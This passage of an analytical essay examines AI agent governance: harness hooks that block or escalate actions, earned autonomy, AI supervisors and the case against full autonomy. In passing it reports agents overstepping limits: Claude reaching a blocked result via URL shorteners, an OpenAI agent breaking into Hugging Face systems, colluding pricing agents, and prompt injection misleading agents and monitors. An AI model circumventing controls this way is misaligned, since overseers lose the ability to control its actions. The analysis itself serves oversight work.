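The two governments' documents differ on how new these risks are. IMDA added its section on multi-agent risks in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies on the first version, and says researchers are still studying how far the risks differ in kind. Reid and colleagues say more definitely that some failures exist only between agents, and that companies therefore have to govern the system as a whole. They accept that much of this resembles managing people, where separate duties and audit trails already work. But they think established practice breaks down when agents fail faster than people can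 react, or when a company runs many copies of one agent with the same flaw. Their position seems better supported, because they identify which old controls still work and where they stop working.

Collusion between pricing agents is the hardest case for both access control and a company's own registry. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and could not communicate, but each could observe the others' prices. An agent that colludes this way stays within its permissions and makes its owner more money, so the owner has little reason to look for a fault. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which is behind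 the seven risk factors, also calls for measures that reach beyond a single company in its September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*: standard agent IDs and registries, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance.

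## Who should oversee agents: people, other AI systems or built-in rules

To stop a bad action before it takes effect, a company can rely on a person, another AI system or a rule written into software. Singh has favoured different combinations of the three since 2024.

### How her view changed

In the introduction to its October 2024 interview with Singh, McKinsey summarised her answer, in its own words, as governance "in the form of continuous human oversight". Singh called human oversight critical while explaining how training data makes models biased, but the continuous part of her method was measurement.

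A month later, when the host of Pioneers of AI asked what she would most like AI to do for her, Singh said she would love to see AI govern other AI systems. She said her company was thinking about how language models could help "create better governance mechanisms". This second idea was fairly modest, since a model that helps write a policy isn't supervising other AI systems. Singh went further on The Neuron's podcast in August 2025, saying that human oversight would not be enough and that AI must supervise AI.

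The white paper she co-wrote in April 2025 divides oversight between people and software. Sherman and colleagues want software to pick out high-impact decisions, such as hiring or large payments, and a person to review them promptly. They would automate what they call "clerical oversight", in which governance staff routinely approve low-risk uses. "Promptly" could allow a person to review a payment an hour after it has gone out, which may be too late.

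Singh mostly treats oversight as a division of labour. She never seems to have wanted a person to approve everything, and she still wants people to handle the consequential cases. But in 2024 she described AI as a copilot for humans, whereas in her July 2026 essay the agent works alone by default and a person steps in only at the dangerous moments.

Her main reason is scale. Singh wrote that the average large enterprise is expected to run more than 150,000 agents by 2028, far more than its human employees, but she gave no source. The figure almost certainly comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2026), which predicted in April that an average global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner's announcement includes no method and no comparison with staff numbers, and Singh's "large enterprise" covers a broader group of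 companies than the Fortune list.

Her argument does not depend on the exact figure. If 150,000 agents each asked for one approval a day, and each approval took a minute, the company would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. With a tenth as many agents, it would still need about 30 people doing nothing but reviewing requests.

### From business intent to a blocked command

Singh's answer in the July 2026 essay is to put the company's decisions into code that runs while the agent works. It involves five steps:

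1. The company sets out its business aims, legal obligations and appetite for risk.
2. It turns these into a policy.
3. Software compiles the policy into code.
4. The code runs inside the agent's harness. Whenever the agent is about to act, the code allows the action, blocks it, escalates it to a person or gives the agent advice.
5. The software keeps a record of each decision, which the company uses to improve the policy.

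*Agent Governance Configuration* (Sherman, 2026) explains why the fourth step is technically feasible. A harness is a *finite state machine*, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them at identifiable events, such as the start of a session or a call to a tool. OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, has 10 kinds of event and Anthropic's Claude Code has 30. A developer can attach a small program called a *hook* to an event. For instance, before a tool call, a hook can check the requested tool and the details of the call against the policy.

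Companies could also place checks at a gateway, but Sherman objects that each gateway covers only the traffic passing through it. A gateway for MCP tools, for example, doesn't cover commands that an agent runs directly on an employee's laptop.

Singh gives the example of a coding agent that has to fix a security issue. It reads the code, proposes a change and prepares a test without interruption, but a person can step in if it tries something destructive. *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) describes how this works at a medium level of caution. The agent may read the code but not the store of passwords, and the harness blocks destructive commands outright. A named person must approve any outside software above a set level of risk before the agent can add it.

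The third step is the hard one because somebody has to define "destructive". A rule that blocks the usual delete command may not stop an agent from running, as a test, a script that deletes the same files. Credo AI promises on its *Agent Governor* product page that an agent "cannot reason around a rule that's wired into its harness". That may be true of the rule, but an agent can still reach the forbidden result by another route, as Claude did with URL shorteners. Sherman, more careful, calls translating policy into settings the most difficult part of governing an agent and describes any set of settings as "a hypothesis about how the agent will behave".

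The "advise" option is also weaker than the other three. In the webinar *Agent Governor*, Elsayed and Sherman warn that instructions in a system prompt are only suggestions, which an agent may misread or an attacker may override. Advice from a hook also reaches the model as text, so it has the same weakness. Sherman accepts that such "steering" leaves the model in control, but recommends it for risks that no explicit rule can cover.

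Some of those risks are serious, however. No simple rule can detect every misleading email to a customer, and a company may not want to rely on advice to prevent them. It would be safer to make the agent ask for approval each time before emailing a customer, or to remove its email tool. Most harnesses already offer both settings.

### How an agent earns more freedom

Singh says an agent should earn more authority by behaving properly within its limits, with evidence that anyone can review, and not because its model did well on a benchmark. The company then widens the limits, but tightens them as soon as the agent's behavior gives it reason to. However much authority an agent earns, Aldana would leave final control to fixed checks and a person wherever the agent writes directly to the systems that hold a company's official records.

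This is a sensible way to treat a new employee, and it is better than a benchmark because the evidence comes from the company's own tools and data. But it takes a lot of evidence. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without a serious failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

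- After 300 clean actions, the true failure rate could still be 1 per cent. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could then fail ten times a day.
- To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean actions.

Earned autonomy therefore works best for frequent actions whose failures do little harm. It provides little evidence about rare actions whose failures do serious harm, which are the ones a company most wants reassurance about. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a vendor may replace the model or an attacker may start sending the agent emails.

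Singh weakens her rule when she writes that a company's hundredth agent inherits "the trust already earned by the ninety-nine before it". The new agent can inherit the earlier agents' controls, but their record is evidence about it only if it uses the same model and tools for similar work.

### What the two products do

Agent Governor is Credo AI's first attempt to sell this. The company released it in July 2026 as a research preview, a test version with no guarantee of service for live use. At launch it worked only with Claude Code, with Codex, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot to follow. An administrator picks one of three ready-made sets of policies (permissive, balanced or strict) and installs it on one machine or across the company. The software records each decision it makes, along with the version of the policy that applied, who started the session and which tool the agent called.

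The product does not yet complete all five of Singh's steps. Credo AI lists the ability to write or upload one's own policy as "coming soon", so for now customers must choose among Credo AI's judgments of acceptable risk. This gap matters because Singh has long held that each company must decide what "good" means.

The other limit is outside Credo AI's control. Sherman says that most agents on the market, especially those built into other applications, offer few or none of the settings his approach needs. He wants the companies that build harnesses to agree on a common set. Until they do, Singh's method suits coding agents much better than the HR or sales agents in the white paper's examples.

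Govern AI Assistant (GAIA) is closer to what Singh described in 2024. In *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)*, Aldana and Stewart (2026) describe an agent that helps governance staff with paperwork. An employee uploads a project plan, and GAIA drafts a description of the proposed use, answers the intake questionnaire and suggests risks and controls from Credo AI's library. GAIA gives its reasoning for each suggestion, which staff can edit, reject or approve.

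The need for faster reviews seems real. In Credo AI's own survey, 45 per cent of organisations lost 11 to 20 hours a week to manual intake, and one director reported that the team had approved six of more than 100 requests for AI projects. But GAIA speeds up the reviews that Singh says do not work for agents, and does not supervise the agents themselves. A tired reviewer could also accept its drafts as readily as a programmer accepts Cursor's edits.

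Credo AI's launch posts and product pages cite no independent test of either product. The company says it uses Agent Governor itself and can now approve more agents for more consequential work, but it has published no error rates. Its website advertises recognition from analysts, including a "Leader" rating from Forrester in 2025. That rating came before Agent Governor existed, and an analyst's ranking of vendors does not measure how many harmful actions a product stops. A useful test would run the same tasks and attacks with and without Agent Governor, and count the harmful actions it missed and the harmless ones it blocked.

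### Whether AI can supervise AI

Agent Governor relies mainly on fixed rules, not the AI supervision Singh called for in August 2025. An AI supervisor would be a second model that monitors an agent's actions and assesses whether the agent should continue. It could evaluate things a rule cannot, such as the tone of an email, and work at the agent's speed.

The white paper discusses a related testing method, *LLM-as-judge*, in which one model grades another's output against a written rubric. Sherman and colleagues say that building a good judge is hard, and deciding what it should measure is harder. A model can check whether marketing copy is coherent, but someone at the company first has to explain the company's style.

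There is also evidence that language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges, so a supervisor built on the same model as the agent may be too lenient with it. The bias may matter less for dangerous commands, because a model that prefers its own writing won't necessarily approve them. A company could use a different model as the supervisor, but different models tend to make the same mistakes, and an instruction hidden in an email could mislead both the agent and a supervisor that reads the email.

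An AI supervisor is most useful as an extra filter that can stop an action or call a person but cannot grant permission on its own. Its mistakes then either delay work or leave the company no worse off than it would be without the supervisor. Singh is right that people cannot read everything, and *The Oversight Fallacy*, an Oregon State University talk based on fieldwork with agents in scientific work, also argues that a human in the loop is not enough. These limits on human review do not show that a model can replace the person.

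### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would set a limit that no agent could earn its way past. All four work at Hugging Face, the company whose systems an OpenAI agent broke into the following year. They rank systems by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
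|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it starts |

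Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each level of autonomy, up to an agent that can write and run any code and could therefore override the controls meant to stop it. They accept that autonomy brings benefits, such as more help for disabled users, but think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" disagrees with Singh less than its title suggests. The paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and Singh wants every agent to have such constraints. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the highest level of autonomy in the paper's table, but if a strict set of hooks constrained it, it would arguably count as semi-autonomous.

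Singh would keep widening an agent's limits as long as its record is good, and names no point at which a company should stop. Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the agent could write code to get around its limits. Their position is stronger for actions that nobody can undo, because a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. For routine work, following it would mean losing a good deal of useful automation to avoid failures that a company could repair. Aldana's ceiling at official records is a reasonable compromise, and Singh's essay would be better if it included a ceiling too.

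### How much to ask of developers

Another objection is that the main duty should fall on the companies that build the models. They can retrain a model that ignores restrictions, while a customer can only restrict what the model does. They also see failures across all their customers. A small business cannot be expected to find flaws that a large laboratory missed.

Singh has never exempted developers from responsibility. In her statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023), she called safety a "shared duty" along the whole chain from model maker to user, and asked for a federal body with the power to regulate the most general models. Her own method also depends on developers, because a company cannot install rules in a harness unless the harness's maker provides a place for them.

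But developers cannot do the whole job, because they do not know which discounts a particular sales agent may offer or who in the company may see salaries. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tells customers in *Zero risk isn't the job*, its guide for heads of security, to grant an agent the narrowest capability that still completes its task. Outside reviews in 2026 also found gaps in how developers monitor their own agents. It makes sense to hold developers responsible for how the model behaves and for the controls they offer, and customers for the permissions they grant.

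Credo AI took a more extreme line when it advertised its October 2026 summit. According to Credo AI's *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, AI developers have not worked out how to govern what agents do because "that isn't a research problem, it's an enterprise one". This is company copy, and it conflicts with the white paper that Singh signed. Sherman and colleagues list several problems that the whole industry had yet to solve:

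- identifying all the actions an agent could take and the environments it could meet, which they say testers need before they can design good evaluations
- detecting harmful behaviour, and probing whether an agent can escape its limits
- tracing how small errors grow into large failures
- testing at scale whether attackers can talk an agent out of its safeguards
- measuring quality in a way that reflects what a company wants.

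Only the last is mainly an enterprise problem, because a company has to decide for itself what it wants. The rest need research. Sherman and colleagues say that major advances in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or formal proofs of safety could let testers do more than observe behaviour. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has published a research agenda on governing agents with 12 main questions and 45 subsidiary ones. The summit could fairly claim instead that companies can do useful work before researchers finish theirs.

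### What she asks of governments

Singh's policy views predate her interest in agents. On Pioneers of AI, she said that "voluntary commitments don't work" and that governments should hold large technology companies to binding limits. In her Senate statement, she proposed mandatory reports on how companies test and govern their AI, including what percentage of investment goes to safety and governance.

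She also favours what she calls adaptive policymaking. Regulators would try a rule in a *sandbox*, a controlled setting where companies can test their compliance without immediate penalties, and revise it if it worked badly. Partnership on AI also supports sandboxes for agents. Singh thinks people hold policymakers to a higher standard than software developers, who release a poor version and then fix it. The comparison has limits, because a company that has rebuilt its systems to meet a rule cannot cheaply reverse the work when the rule changes, though trying rules on a small group first reduces that cost.

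Her third message is that trust is a competitive advantage, and that companies which govern AI only to satisfy regulators will lose. This is hard to square with her first message, because if good governance wins customers, companies should not need a law to make them adopt it. Her Senate statement suggests a way to reconcile the two. Buyers can reward a safer vendor only if they can tell which one is safer, and compulsory disclosure on common benchmarks would let them compare. This argument is better than the general claim that trust is an advantage, but it still needs evidence that buyers would use the reports.

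Credo AI's products turn some of these outside rules into checks. The company describes Agent Governor's ready-made policies as aligned with the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, but does not list on the product page which article or clause each rule serves. Using aligned policies also does not by itself make a company compliant. According to Singh, ISO 42001 covers whether a company has a responsible AI policy and someone in charge of it. A hook cannot provide either, though its records could help show an auditor that staff apply the policy.

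In September 2026, Credo AI added AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents, to its main platform, saying this would give customers a stronger path to an independent audit. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is also working with the American accountants' body AICPA on a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Outside auditors would provide the independent check that Singh's original method lacked.

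Credo AI seems not to have responded to the main US consultation on the security of agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), which compiles a selection of the replies for the Technology Policy Institute, does not include one from the company, and no other submission by it on agents has come to light. Respondents who shared its views included several who wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model and others who wanted human review to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. The most common request, however, was to extend existing security frameworks rather than create a new regime.

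Wallsten and Lam also warn that a standard or a mandatory enforcement layer can favour firms whose products already fit it. Even voluntary standards, they add, become hard to avoid once courts and insurers rely on them. Credo AI would gain from a rule that required runtime enforcement. Sherman says the company does not want to write the standard for harnesses itself, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.
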